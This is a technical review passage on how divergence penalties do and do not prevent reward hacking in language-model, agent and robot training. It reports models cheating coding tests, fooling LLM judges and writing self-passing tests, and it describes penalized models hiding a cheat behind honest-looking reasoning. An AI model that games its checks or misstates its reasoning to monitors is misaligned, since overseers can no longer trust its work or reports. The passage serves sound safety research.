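Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two divergences in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the kind of training that Stiennon and colleagues used for summaries. The policy started as a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, already trained on examples of good answers, and this starting model was also the reference. A reward model with 70 million parameters served as the proxy, and one with 8 billion stood in for the true reward. They ran each setting with five random seeds.

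The reference had a median true reward of 16.37. The KL penalty at its best coefficient raised this to 16.81, and the chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.94, while training with no penalty resulted in 9.16.

| Coefficient | True reward, KL | True reward, chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00008 | 8.80 | 9.20 |
| 0.00025 | 9.48 | 14.05 |
| 0.0008 | 8.84 | 16.94 |
| 0.0025 | 14.22 | 16.84 |
| 0.008 | 12.73 | 16.71 |
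| 0.025 | 16.81 | 16.59 |
| 0.08 | 16.52 | 16.43 |
| 0.25 | 16.33 | 16.22 |
| 0.8 | 16.25 | 16.13 |

The best results with chi-squared and KL are close, but good results are easier to reach with chi-squared, which beat the reference at five of the nine coefficients, while KL did so at only two. Chi-squared was also more consistent across seeds. Laidlaw and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare the trained models' answers with the reference's. At the best coefficients, the win rate over five seeds ranged from 51.98% to 53.98% with chi-squared and from 11.93% to 53.75% with KL. Although this KL coefficient gave the best median, one of its five runs had hacked the reward.

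Even the good runs improved little on the reference, with median win rates of 52.83% for chi-squared and 51.50% for KL. The 8-billion-parameter model is also an imperfect measure of what people want. Laidlaw and colleagues did not use it as a training target because they found that a policy could also hack it with enough optimization.

The comparison is also limited because Laidlaw and colleagues put both penalties in the loss and used K3, applied to the whole response, as their KL term. The K3 term's push against a response levels off as the response becomes more likely than under the reference, while the chi-squared term's push keeps growing in proportion to the probability ratio. The experiment is good evidence against that form of the KL penalty, but K1 in the reward might have done better. Chi-squared has since been used as a form of pessimism in methods that learn directly from preference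 data.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

The rare hack in the example had a fixed advantage, but *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers proxies whose errors can be enormous. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being good when people make it a target.

They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. The important property is how quickly extreme values become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a threshold t shrinks more slowly than e^(−at) for every a > 0, as when it shrinks like a power of t. Otherwise it is light-tailed, like the normal distribution.

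If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference. Constructing such a policy takes three steps.

1. Choose a high threshold t.
2. Raise the probability of a response that scores above t to c/t, where c is the desired gain, and scale down the rest to match. The average proxy reward rises by roughly c or more.
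3. Move the threshold higher. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) × ln(1/p), where p is the reference's probability of exceeding t. With a heavy tail, ln(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the cost falls towards zero.

The table shows how much KL divergence is needed to gain at least about 10 points with a power-law tail (p = 1/t³) and with a light tail (p = e^(−t)).

| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding it | KL, heavy tail (nats) | KL, light tail (nats) | Chi-squared, heavy tail |
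|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 | 100,000,000 |

With the light tail, raising the threshold doesn't reduce the KL divergence, and gaining 10 points requires at least 7.6 nats. The chi-squared divergence rises with the threshold. In general, the gain in average proxy reward can't exceed the proxy's standard deviation under the reference times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. A chi-squared penalty therefore closes this loophole whenever that standard deviation is finite.

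Kwa and colleagues show that when the true reward is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the reference has an average true reward that exceeds the reference's by at most a vanishing amount. Proxy reward grows without limit, but the designers gain nothing. This part of the result requires no assumption about how error and true reward are related. The theorem extends to language models because each token is added to the text and the reward depends only on the finished response. "Catastrophic" here means that all benefit disappears. The true reward need not fall much, since the policy behaves like the reference nearly all the time, so the outcome may not be reward hacking in the strict sense.

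The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that proxy reward and KL divergence would grow together. They also prove that if the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. Independence is a strong assumption. If the proxy's errors are large for mediocre responses and zero for excellent ones, selecting for extreme scores picks out mediocre responses that the proxy happens to overrate, even though the proxy is right on average at every level of quality.

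Kwa and colleagues sampled tens of thousands of token sequences and scored them with two open reward models to find out which case applies. The scores looked light-tailed, except for one ambiguous result on random tokens. A search for high-scoring gibberish found nothing that a policy could exploit at a low enough KL divergence. A policy that produced the best sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 points. Kwa and colleagues conclude that heavy tails probably don't explain the overoptimization that Gao, Schulman and Hilton charted in 2022, in which true reward rose and then fell as training against small reward models continued. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and true reward are not independent.

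Designers can fix heavy tails by making the reward bounded or light-tailed, for example by clipping each score to a fixed range. The limit has to apply to individual scores, because if designers limit only the average, the best policies still keep KL near zero and bring no real improvement. Clipping can also create a new error where extreme outcomes matter. For example, a trading agent gets the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one if both are past the clipping limit.

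Bounded rewards don't prevent ordinary rare hacks, which need only a modest advantage. For example, a reward for passing tests is bounded because a program either passes or fails, yet models still learn to cheat on tests.

### Which recipes keep the penalty

Many developers now train reasoning models on problems where a fixed rule checks the final answer. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) report in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the KL penalty for such tasks, while the Kimi team kept it to stabilize training. *Inverse Reasoning Models* also sets the penalty's coefficient to zero, but *iGRPO* keeps the penalty. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert distinguishes between the use of the penalty with rule-checked rewards and its use in RLHF.

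*Learning When to Think* (2026) trains a model to decide how long to reason, and uses no KL penalty. It explains that the penalty would make it harder for the model to discover behaviours that the starting model rarely produces, such as answering quickly or breaking off its reasoning early. This objection follows from the formula for the best policy, in which the penalty suppresses rare good strategies and rare hacks alike, so removing the penalty makes both easier to learn.

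Ackermann and colleagues measured both effects on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models, once with a rule that checked the answer and once with a language model as judge. The judge received the correct answer and graded each response from 1 to 5. The table shows percentage accuracy on test problems.

| Training | Rule, 0.5B model | Rule, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
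|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

With the rule, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by eight points and did not help the larger one. With the judge, training without the penalty ruined the 1.5-billion-parameter model, while training with it produced a useful one. Unpenalized models had learned to fool the judge, and the smaller one did so with piles of brackets and invented HTML tags.

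Ackermann and colleagues propose gradient regularization, which penalizes the size of the gradient rather than distance from a reference. This steers training away from narrow peaks, where a small change in the model would sharply alter the proxy reward. They argue that hacks often sit on such peaks, but acknowledge that the method could favour a hack on a broad one.

They also tried replacing the reference with the current model at regular intervals. According to the formula for the best policy, each replacement multiplies the probabilities by another e^(R/β), so k rounds with coefficient β end at the same best policy as one round with β/k. In theory, the resets therefore only weaken the penalty. But they raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate on summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed coefficient did as well. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gain to flatter peaks.

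The KL penalty does not always prevent reward hacking when a model is trained against a judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on tasks with no checkable answer, using a 14-billion-parameter judge as the proxy and a much larger judge as the standard. KL coefficients of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 all resulted in about as much reward hacking as using no penalty.

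Practice for language agents is harder to summarize. Çağatan and Zhao kept a light KL penalty of 0.01 for their gridworld agents, which still hacked the reward. In *Never Stop Thinking*, Li and Shi (2026) use KL to move a voice agent towards a larger teacher model rather than keep it near its starting point. The teacher grades every token the agent produces, and the divergence from the teacher is the training signal. At a higher learning rate, the agent collapsed into near-silence.

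### Direct tests on coding tasks

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that models that learned to cheat in the company's real coding environments also misbehaved on unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) with open models and varied the KL coefficient. They used programming problems that the models could seldom solve and left three ways to cheat the tests. The prompt described the cheats and asked the model not to use them. They trained four models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, using coefficients of 0, 0.005 and 0.02. Each model learned to hack at most of these values. In one run, a 32-billion-parameter model learned to hack and later stopped.

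A rough calculation suggests why the penalty did so little. GRPO and its relatives divide rewards by their standard deviation within each group of responses. If the responses differ only in whether they pass, a pass scores at least two units more than a failure. At a coefficient of 0.02, raising a hack's probability from 1 in 10,000 to certainty adds a penalty of 9.2 × 0.02, or about 0.18 units. To limit the hack's probability to 50%, the coefficient would have to be about 0.2 with K1 in the reward and about 1 with K3 in the loss. These runs probably needed even higher coefficients, since the reference was given the same description of the cheats and may have used them more often than 1 time in 10,000. However, Shah and colleagues tested values up to 1 on mathematics and found that accuracy fell as the coefficient rose.

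The penalty's one clear effect was on the reasoning that models write before they answer. In a follow-up from June 2026, UK AISI trained the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model with three seeds. The model learned to hack with or without the penalty, but with the penalty it more often described an honest attempt at the problem in its reasoning while cheating in its code. In Qwen-2.5-32B, the penalty raised the share of such mismatches from about 70% to nearly 100%.

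This probably happens because the penalty covers every token, including the reasoning. Text that plans a cheat is improbable under the reference, and these cheats were simple enough to carry out without planning. The model could therefore keep the reward and reduce the penalty by reasoning as the reference would. When UK AISI applied the penalty only to the final code, mismatches fell by about half. A small deduction for mismatched reasoning eliminated the mismatches, but the model kept hacking. A light KL penalty can thus leave a hack in place and make it harder to detect by monitoring the reasoning. UK AISI adds that outsiders do not know whether the leading closed laboratories use such a penalty.

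Two other coding and task experiments had better results with a modified KL penalty. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model learned to define its own test function that always passes. Without regularization, 49.8% of its responses did this and gave a wrong solution. PPR, a method that uses a KL penalty with a weight of 0.05, reduced the hacking, even under the system prompt used in training.

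*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* applies the penalty only to the prompt. A language model predicts each next token as it reads the prompt, and the method keeps these predictions close to the reference's while leaving the response unpenalized. On three tasks, hacking stayed below 3%, compared with up to 100% in standard training, and accuracy was as good or better. The penalty limits how far training can change the model's internal representation of the task, which the paper's experiments suggest is where the hacking behaviour develops. It is not really a penalty on actions, because the model does not choose the words of its prompt.

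## How small changes in action lead to very different states

In a simulated insulin controller, the hacking policy's doses are only slightly smaller than the reference's, yet the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. An action-space penalty can therefore miss the hack, and none of those that Laidlaw and colleagues tried in this simulator improved on the reference.

Suppose, for example, that the reference's doses are normally distributed around the right amount with a standard deviation of one unit, and the trained policy's doses have the same spread but average 0.1 units less. The KL divergence between two normal distributions of equal width is half the square of the shift in standard deviations, so each dose adds 0.005 nats. After 400 doses, the trained policy has given the patient 40 units too little on average, while the standard deviation of the total is only 20 units.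 A shortfall of at least 40 units happens in about one in 44 runs under the reference and in half of all runs under the trained policy. The total divergence over the 400 doses is 2 nats, although the average per dose is still 0.005 nats.

A real controller gives more insulin when glucose rises, so the shortfall would not grow forever, but in the simulator it grew enough to harm the patient.

### Why no average charge on actions gives a guarantee

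KL and chi-squared belong to a family of measures called f-divergences, which average a function of the probability ratio:

D(P‖Q) = Σ Q(x) × f(P(x)/Q(x))

The function f must be convex and continuous, with f(1) = 0. KL uses f(u) = u × ln u, and chi-squared uses f(u) = u² − 1. Theorem A.5 of Laidlaw and colleagues covers every penalty of the form

g((1 − γ) × E[D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + …])

where Dₜ is the f-divergence between the two policies' action probabilities in the state at step t, and the average runs over the trained policy's runs. The function g can be any strictly increasing function with g(0) = 0, such as multiplication by a coefficient or a square root.

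According to the theorem, no choice of f and g rules out reward hacking in every environment. For any correlation r between 0 and 1, there is an environment with an r-correlated proxy in which some policy beats the reference on proxy reward minus penalty but earns less true reward. This environment is constructed after the penalty is fixed, with a horizon long enough that the penalty fails.

That environment has four states. In three of them, the agent stays where it is whatever it does. In state 3, one action keeps the agent there and the other moves it permanently to state 4. The true reward favours state 3 and the proxy favours state 4. The paper's general formulas give the following figures for a discount factor of 0.99 and a correlation of 0.5.

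| State | True reward | Proxy reward | Share of starts | Reference's share of time | New policy's share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 3 | +1 | −1 | 24.9% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| 4 | −1 | +1 | 0.1% | 12.5% | 16.7% |

The reference leaves state 3 with a probability of 1% per step, and the new policy leaves with a probability of 2%. This change moves a third of the time spent in state 3 to state 4. The reference has a return of zero under both the proxy and the true reward. The new policy has a proxy return of 0.083 and a true return of −0.083, so it is reward hacking in the strict sense.

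The KL divergence between the two policies is 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.01) + 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.99), or 0.0039 nats, in state 3 and zero in the other states. Since the new policy spends 8.3% of its time in state 3, the average is 0.00033 nats per step. The gain in proxy reward is about 254 times as large, so the new policy beats the reference unless the coefficient exceeds about 254. At a discount factor of 0.999, that threshold rises to about 2,600. The proof relies on this growth. As the discount factor approaches 1, the gain stays above a fixed amount while the average divergence shrinks towards zero.

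*Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) bounds how far small changes in action can shift the states a policy visits. Summed over all states, the absolute difference in how often two policies visit each state is at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average total variation distance between their actions, where γ is the discount factor. Total variation distance is the largest difference in the probability of any one event under two distributions. The multiplier is 198 at a discount factor of 0.99. In the four-state example, the actual multiplier is about 66.

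A coefficient of 254 doesn't remove the problem either. Doubling the exit probability no longer improves the regularized objective, but a small increase still does, because the gain from a small increase is proportional to its size and the KL divergence to its square. The best policy at this coefficient leaves state 3 with a probability of about 1.4% per step and has a true return of −0.043. Such a coefficient would also block useful changes. Suppose the reference takes an excellent action 10% of the time at the first step. Making that action certain would incur a penalty of 0.01 × ln 10 × 254, or 5.8, while no policy can gain more than 2 when rewards lie between −1 and 1.

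The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it does not show that action-space penalties usually fail or that training would find the harmful policy. Designers who know the horizon can set the coefficient to suit it.

### Limiting the total divergence

The factor (1 − γ) in the penalty turns a total into an average. Without it, the KL term in the example is 0.033 nats, and a coefficient of about 2.5 is enough to make the new policy score below the reference. At any one discount factor, the two versions differ only in scale, so adjusting the coefficient could make them equivalent. But the coefficient needed for the total barely changes with the horizon, reaching 2.6 at a discount factor of 0.999.

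The total also has a useful meaning, which comes from writing out the probability of a whole history:

Pr(history) = Pr(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) × Pr(s₁|s₀, a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × …

The policy controls only the π terms. The starting state and the transitions follow the same probabilities under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio, and the logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum. The KL divergence between whole histories is therefore the expected sum of the divergences at each step:

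KL(histories) = E[KL₀ + KL₁ + KL₂ + …]

*Guided Policy Search as Approximate Mirror Descent* (2016) derives this for a kind of controller common in robotics. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) proves it for conversational agents, where the other speaker's replies are part of the environment and cancel in the same way.

A limit on this sum also limits how much the states can change. Any summary of a history, such as the final glucose level, discards information, and discarding information can't increase KL divergence. *Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the divergence between histories equals the divergence between summaries plus a term that is never negative, the average divergence between histories with the same summary.

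The same reasoning applies to occupancy measures. If each run stops with probability 1 − γ after every step, the state in which it stops is distributed according to the state occupancy measure. That state is determined by the run's history, so the KL divergence between two policies' state occupancy measures is at most the discounted sum of their action divergences. The four-state example is consistent with this bound.

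| KL divergence between the two policies | Nats | Coefficient needed to make the new policy lose |
|---|---|---|
| Actions, average per step | 0.00033 | 254 |
| State occupancy measures | 0.014 | 5.9 |
| Actions, discounted total | 0.033 | 2.5 |

The total is larger than the state divergence because an agent can leave state 3 at any step and still end up in state 4. The agent's history includes when it left, which can't be recovered from the state alone.

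We can derive a limit on harm from this, though Laidlaw and colleagues do not state one. Suppose both rewards lie between −1 and 1. Let D be the discounted total KL divergence and β its coefficient.

1. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, the total variation distance between the two occupancy measures is at most √(D/2).
2. Neither return can therefore change by more than 2 × √(D/2), or √(2D).
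3. A policy that beats the reference after the penalty must gain more than βD in proxy reward, so βD is less than √(2D), and √(2D) is less than 2/β.
4. The policy's true return is therefore less than 2/β below the reference's.

With a coefficient of 20, penalizing the total keeps the loss below 0.1 for a run of any length. Penalizing the average with the same coefficient and a discount factor of 0.99 would only limit the loss to 10, which is useless because the largest possible loss is 2. This does not contradict Theorem A.5, because a penalty on the total can still allow a small loss of true reward. The size of that loss no longer depends on the horizon.

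Designers usually don't discount later tokens when training language models. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the length of the response then plays a role similar to 1/(1 − γ). In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) bound the resulting shift in the text a model has written so far by the square root of half the summed KL divergence. They compare the copy of a model that generates training text with the copy that training updates, but the same mathematics applies to a model and its reference.

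One of their examples has 4,096 tokens, with a divergence of at most 0.0001 nats at each. Between a trained model and its reference, that would allow a total divergence of 0.41 nats, which could raise the frequency of a hack from 1% to at most about 19% of responses. With ten times as many tokens and the same divergence per token, the limit is about 94%. Training code that averages the penalty over tokens would apply the same penalty in both cases.

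A total budget also has a weakness, because it is an average over runs. Li and colleagues point out that two policies can differ by a nat in a rare enough context while their total divergence stays close to zero. If a model behaves very differently in a situation that comes up once in 10,000 training runs, the total barely changes. The budget then gives little protection if that situation becomes common after deployment.

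### Why the two penalties agree for plain text

Laidlaw and colleagues prove in Lemma A.6 that, for language models that write a single response, the action divergence averaged over prompts equals the occupancy divergence. This holds for every f-divergence. The lemma treats the whole response as one action and the prompt as the only state. Prompts come from the same distribution whichever model answers them, so the probability of the prompt cancels in the ratio of the two models' probabilities for each prompt-response pair.

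In Lemma A.7, each token is an action and the state is all the text so far. The lemma requires a deterministic environment in which exactly one sequence of actions leads to each state. Text generation from a given prompt meets both conditions, since a model can reach a sentence only by writing its tokens in order. When both conditions hold, the KL divergence between occupancy measures equals the discounted sum of the action divergences, without the factor (1 − γ). State 4 in the earlier example violates the second condition, because an agent can reach it after any number of steps in state 3.

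The second lemma covers only KL divergence, which adds up over steps because it uses a logarithm, whereas chi-squared divergence compounds. In the invented insulin example, the chi-squared divergences of the 400 doses add up to about 4, but the divergence between whole histories is about 54. Designers who want chi-squared to penalize rare events strongly have to apply it to whole responses or to occupancy measures, since adding up per-token penalties would weaken it.

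### What counts as a state for a tool-using agent

Laidlaw and colleagues expect action and occupancy penalties to diverge once developers train language agents over several turns or with tools. Whether they do depends on the definition of "state." *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, contrasts ordinary chatbot training, where the model gives one response to one prompt, with training an agent that acts repeatedly on a world whose full state it sees only in part. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) also separates the state of the environment from the history on which the agent acts. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent reads its interaction history, writes a command such as a search or a click, and receives the next page.

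KL penalties on actions and on states are still equal when the state is the full transcript, including everything the tools returned. Lemma A.7 doesn't cover this case, because tools can return random results, which violates its first condition. The penalties are equal anyway because those results have the same probabilities under both policies, so they cancel, and because only one path leads to each transcript.

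If the state is the condition of files, accounts or databases, many transcripts can lead to the same state. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses this definition to test customer-service agents, comparing the database at the end of a conversation with the one a correct solution would have produced. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) describes a training method that finds steps at which different runs reached the same environment state and compares what the agent did next. The method beat earlier ones on WebShop and on ALFWorld, another test environment, and would reduce to plain GRPO if states never recurred. Shani and colleagues allow an intermediate definition, in which the state is the user's request plus a summary of the tool results so far.

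Because the history and the environment determine the database, a limit on the total KL divergence between transcripts also limits how much the database can change. But transcripts can differ in many harmless ways. In a hypothetical example, training makes an agent more polite, which adds 0.01 nats per token over a conversation of 2,000 tokens, or 20 nats in total, although the agent leaves every database exactly as the reference would. Now suppose that training raises the share of conversations in which the agent issues an improper refund from 1% to 50%. This requires only 1.6 nats. A KL limit high enough to allow the politeness would also allow the refunds, while a penalty on differences in the database from the reference would apply only to the refunds.

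Measuring only the final state of the database overlooks how the agent reached it. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), which also judges agents by the final state, acknowledges this limitation. The agents tested by Roth and colleagues opened a file containing the solution to a word game, which left the file unchanged. A penalty based on the state of the files would be zero, but the command to open the file is in the transcript.

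## Keeping robots near recorded motion and demonstrations

Robot designers often have recordings of good behaviour, and the kind of recording largely determines which penalty they can use. Motion capture of a walking dog shows where each limb was, but not what commands a robot's motors would need to move the same way. Designers then have states without actions, so they can penalize unusual states but not unusual actions. When a person steers the robot by remote control, the log also contains the commands, so designers can train a policy on them and penalize departures from its actions.

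### How a motion prior scores movement

*AMP* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) introduced adversarial motion priors for animated characters in a physics simulator. Alongside the policy, the method trains a second network, called a discriminator, that scores short pieces of movement.

1. The character acts, and the simulator records each pair of successive states.
2. The discriminator learns to give a score of 1 to pairs from the motion recordings and −1 to pairs from the character.
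3. Each of the character's pairs earns a style reward of 1 − 0.25 × (score − 1)², with a minimum of zero.
4. The policy trains on a weighted sum of this style reward and the task reward. Peng and colleagues gave each a weight of 0.5.
5. The cycle repeats, so the discriminator keeps adjusting to the character's latest movements.

The style reward acts as a state-space penalty because the character loses reward when it moves in ways the recordings don't show. A perfectly trained discriminator's score for a movement would depend only on how often the character makes it compared with how often it appears in the recordings.

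| Frequency of the movement, relative to the recordings | Discriminator's score | Style reward |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth as often | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Equally often | 0 | 0.75 |
| 10 times as often | −0.82 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 times as often | −0.998 | 0.002 |
| Absent from the recordings | −1 | 0 |

Peng and colleagues relate this objective to the chi-squared divergence. But while a chi-squared penalty has no upper limit, the agent can lose at most the whole style reward, so a large enough task reward can outweigh that loss.

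The discriminator's inputs describe only the character's body: its overall velocity, the rotation and velocity of each joint, and the positions of its hands and feet. Peng and colleagues left out everything specific to the task so that the same prior could serve several tasks, so a character that moved naturally while dribbling a football to the wrong place would lose no style reward.

The style reward is itself a learned proxy, and some characters earned it without making the intended movement. One was supposed to copy a front flip but shuffled forwards instead, which kept it from falling. When the discriminator's inputs left out velocities, a character that was supposed to roll instead held a fixed pose on the ground.

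The recordings also limited what the characters could do. With varied recordings, a character told to move at speeds of up to 5 metres per second earned 0.90 of the maximum task return. With recordings of only walking, it never learned to run and earned 0.46.

### A robot dog with and without the prior

Escontrela, Peng and colleagues applied the method to a four-legged robot in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (2022). The task reward measured how well the robot matched a commanded speed and turning rate. For the style reward, they adapted 4.5 seconds of motion capture from a German Shepherd to the robot's body. They compared this prior with 13 hand-written style terms, most of which penalized unwanted behaviour such as high torque, and with no style reward.

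The table shows their results in simulation. Cost of transport is mechanical power divided by the product of weight and speed, so a lower figure means the robot uses less energy to cover the same distance.

| Commanded speed (m/s) | Speed reached: no style reward / hand-written / prior | Cost of transport: no style reward / hand-written / prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.42 / 0.41 / 0.36 | 14.03 / 1.54 / 1.07 |
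| 0.8 | 0.82 / 0.88 / 0.77 | 8.00 / 1.37 / 0.93 |
| 1.2 | 1.22 / 1.28 / 1.11 | 6.05 / 1.40 / 1.02 |
| 1.6 | 1.61 / 1.67 / 1.52 | 5.18 / 1.41 / 1.12 |

The policy with no style reward came closest to the commanded speed in three of the four tests. It did so by vibrating the robot's feet violently against the ground, which exploited inaccuracies in the simulator and used about 5 to 13 times as much energy as the policy with the motion prior. A motion prior can easily detect this hack, because the vibration is visible in any two successive states and dogs don't move that way.

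The hand-written terms also stopped the vibration. At 0.4 metres per second, they cut the cost of transport from 14.03 to 1.54, mostly by removing the hack. The cost was lower still with the prior, at 1.07, but this is better evidence of an efficient gait than of resistance to hacking. With the prior, designers also don't have to write and tune 13 terms.

The policy trained with the prior also worked on the real robot, where it switched from a pace to a canter as the commanded speed rose from 1 to 2 metres per second. Escontrela and colleagues judged the vibrating policy too violent to deploy, so they did not compare against an unregularized policy on hardware.

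### Motion priors for humanoid robots

Recent work on humanoids uses the same basic method but divides the recordings and weights the rewards differently. *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* (2026) uses one discriminator for getting up after a fall and another for walking and running. *Humanoid Dodgeball* (2026) uses 90 clips of people dodging and trains a separate discriminator for each of four directions. Dividing the recordings makes the reference stricter, because with a single pooled set, a robot that crawled when it should walk might still resemble the recordings of people getting up.

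*Manipulate as Human* (2025) applies motion priors to handling objects, with the balance between task and style set by hand before training. *DAMP* (2026) adjusts this balance dynamically. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026) adds an adapter to the discriminator and trains the adapter with a separate objective, while the discriminator keeps its original objective.

These projects use priors mainly to make movement natural and physically feasible, but a robot can move naturally and still exploit its task reward. Some designers don't rely on the prior alone even to prevent harsh movement. *PhysHSI* (2025), a system for humanoids that interact with objects, separately penalizes joint torque and speed, and the walking and recovery system penalizes energy use and falls.

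### Staying close to a policy trained on demonstrations

Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Developers first train it to copy demonstrations and then often improve it with reinforcement learning, during which the demonstration-trained policy can serve as the reference for an action-space penalty.

In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) used such a penalty on real robots at Physical Intelligence. They froze a VLA and trained a small network to refine its proposed movements, ten time steps at a time. The penalty is a coefficient times the squared distance between the refined and proposed movements. This is proportional to the KL divergence between two normal distributions centered on those movements, if both have the same fixed width.

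The robots practised driving a screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in a charger and an Ethernet cable. They became up to three times faster on the hardest part of these tasks, and success on the screw task rose from 20% to 65%. On the Ethernet task, removing the penalty hurt performance more than removing any other component, because the small network then had to search the full range of possible movements. Even with the penalty, the robot learned to press and wiggle the connector, which no demonstrator had done, and half of its insertions were faster than every human demonstration.

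A person judged whether each attempt succeeded, so the robot had no learned success detector to exploit. The ablation is therefore evidence that the penalty helps learning, but not that it prevents reward hacking. *VLA-Precision* (2026) provides the same kind of evidence. It found that without a term for imitating human corrections, a robot improved more slowly and people had to intervene more often.

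An imitation term can also do harm if its data change during training. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026) tested policies on simulated manipulation tasks after discarding the original demonstrations. Policies that kept cloning their own new experience degraded severely, while those trained with the pretrained policy frozen kept improving. Cloning recent experience has the same weakness as repeatedly replacing the reference with a newer checkpoint.

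In *MAGNIFIED*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a KL penalty when training a language model to plan a car's path. They included the penalty to preserve the model's output format and to stop it from forgetting earlier training. Before reinforcement learning, 10.10% of planned paths overlapped with another road user. Training on a reward that counted only overlaps reduced this to 8.76%. Because overlap was both the training reward and the test measure, this improvement does not show whether the penalty prevents hacking.

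In the same experiments, the share of paths that left the road rose slightly, from 5.60% to 5.88%, after training with a reward that penalized only overlaps. It fell to 3.68% when Chen and colleagues added a penalty for off-road driving.

*Towards VLA-Dreamer* (2026) proposes training a VLA inside a learned world model and keeping it near its pretrained behaviour, partly to prevent it from exploiting the world model's errors. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) combines reinforcement learning with a loss for imitating real-world data. This loss might similarly discourage movements that work only in simulation.

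### Opening the wrong drawer

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test of a learned robot reward. They trained a robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They used a diffusion policy, which turns random noise into movements step by step, rather than a VLA. The proxy reward came from Robometer, a model that estimates the probability of success from eight camera frames and the instruction.

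Luo and colleagues compared this reward with the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. They also tested a repaired version of Robometer, described below. They trained the policies in simulation, then ran them on a real arm for 120 trials per row of the table. Figures are percentages of trials, and "wrong drawer" means that the robot pulled the upper drawer and failed at the task.

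| Training reward | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 17.2 | 14.1 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Robometer | 27.4 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| Simulator's measurement | 31.1 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Repaired Robometer | 31.3 | 16.0 | 18.3 | 10.8 |

Robometer training increased both success and wrong-drawer failures, so a developer who tracked only the success rate would have missed the rise in failures. Whether this is reward hacking in the strict sense depends on how bad it is to open the wrong drawer. In simulation, success rose by 10.2 points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9, so the true reward fell if, for the designers, opening the wrong drawer is at least 94% as bad as opening the right one is good.

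A penalty for distance from the initial policy is poorly suited to preventing this failure, because the initial policy already opens the wrong drawer in about one trial in seven. Raising that rate from 14.1% to 25.0% is a KL divergence of only 0.04 nats between the outcome distributions, and a chi-squared divergence of 0.10. The policies trained on Robometer and on the simulator's measurement were also almost equally far from the initial policy, at 2.46 and 2.33 nats per decision, so monitoring the KL divergence would not have revealed the problem.

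The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty explains why successes and wrong-drawer failures both became more common. When the penalty is heavy, an outcome becomes more frequent if its average proxy reward is above the overall average. Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, while the average over all attempts was 0.32. A heavier penalty therefore reduces the increase in wrong-drawer failures, but also the increase in successes.

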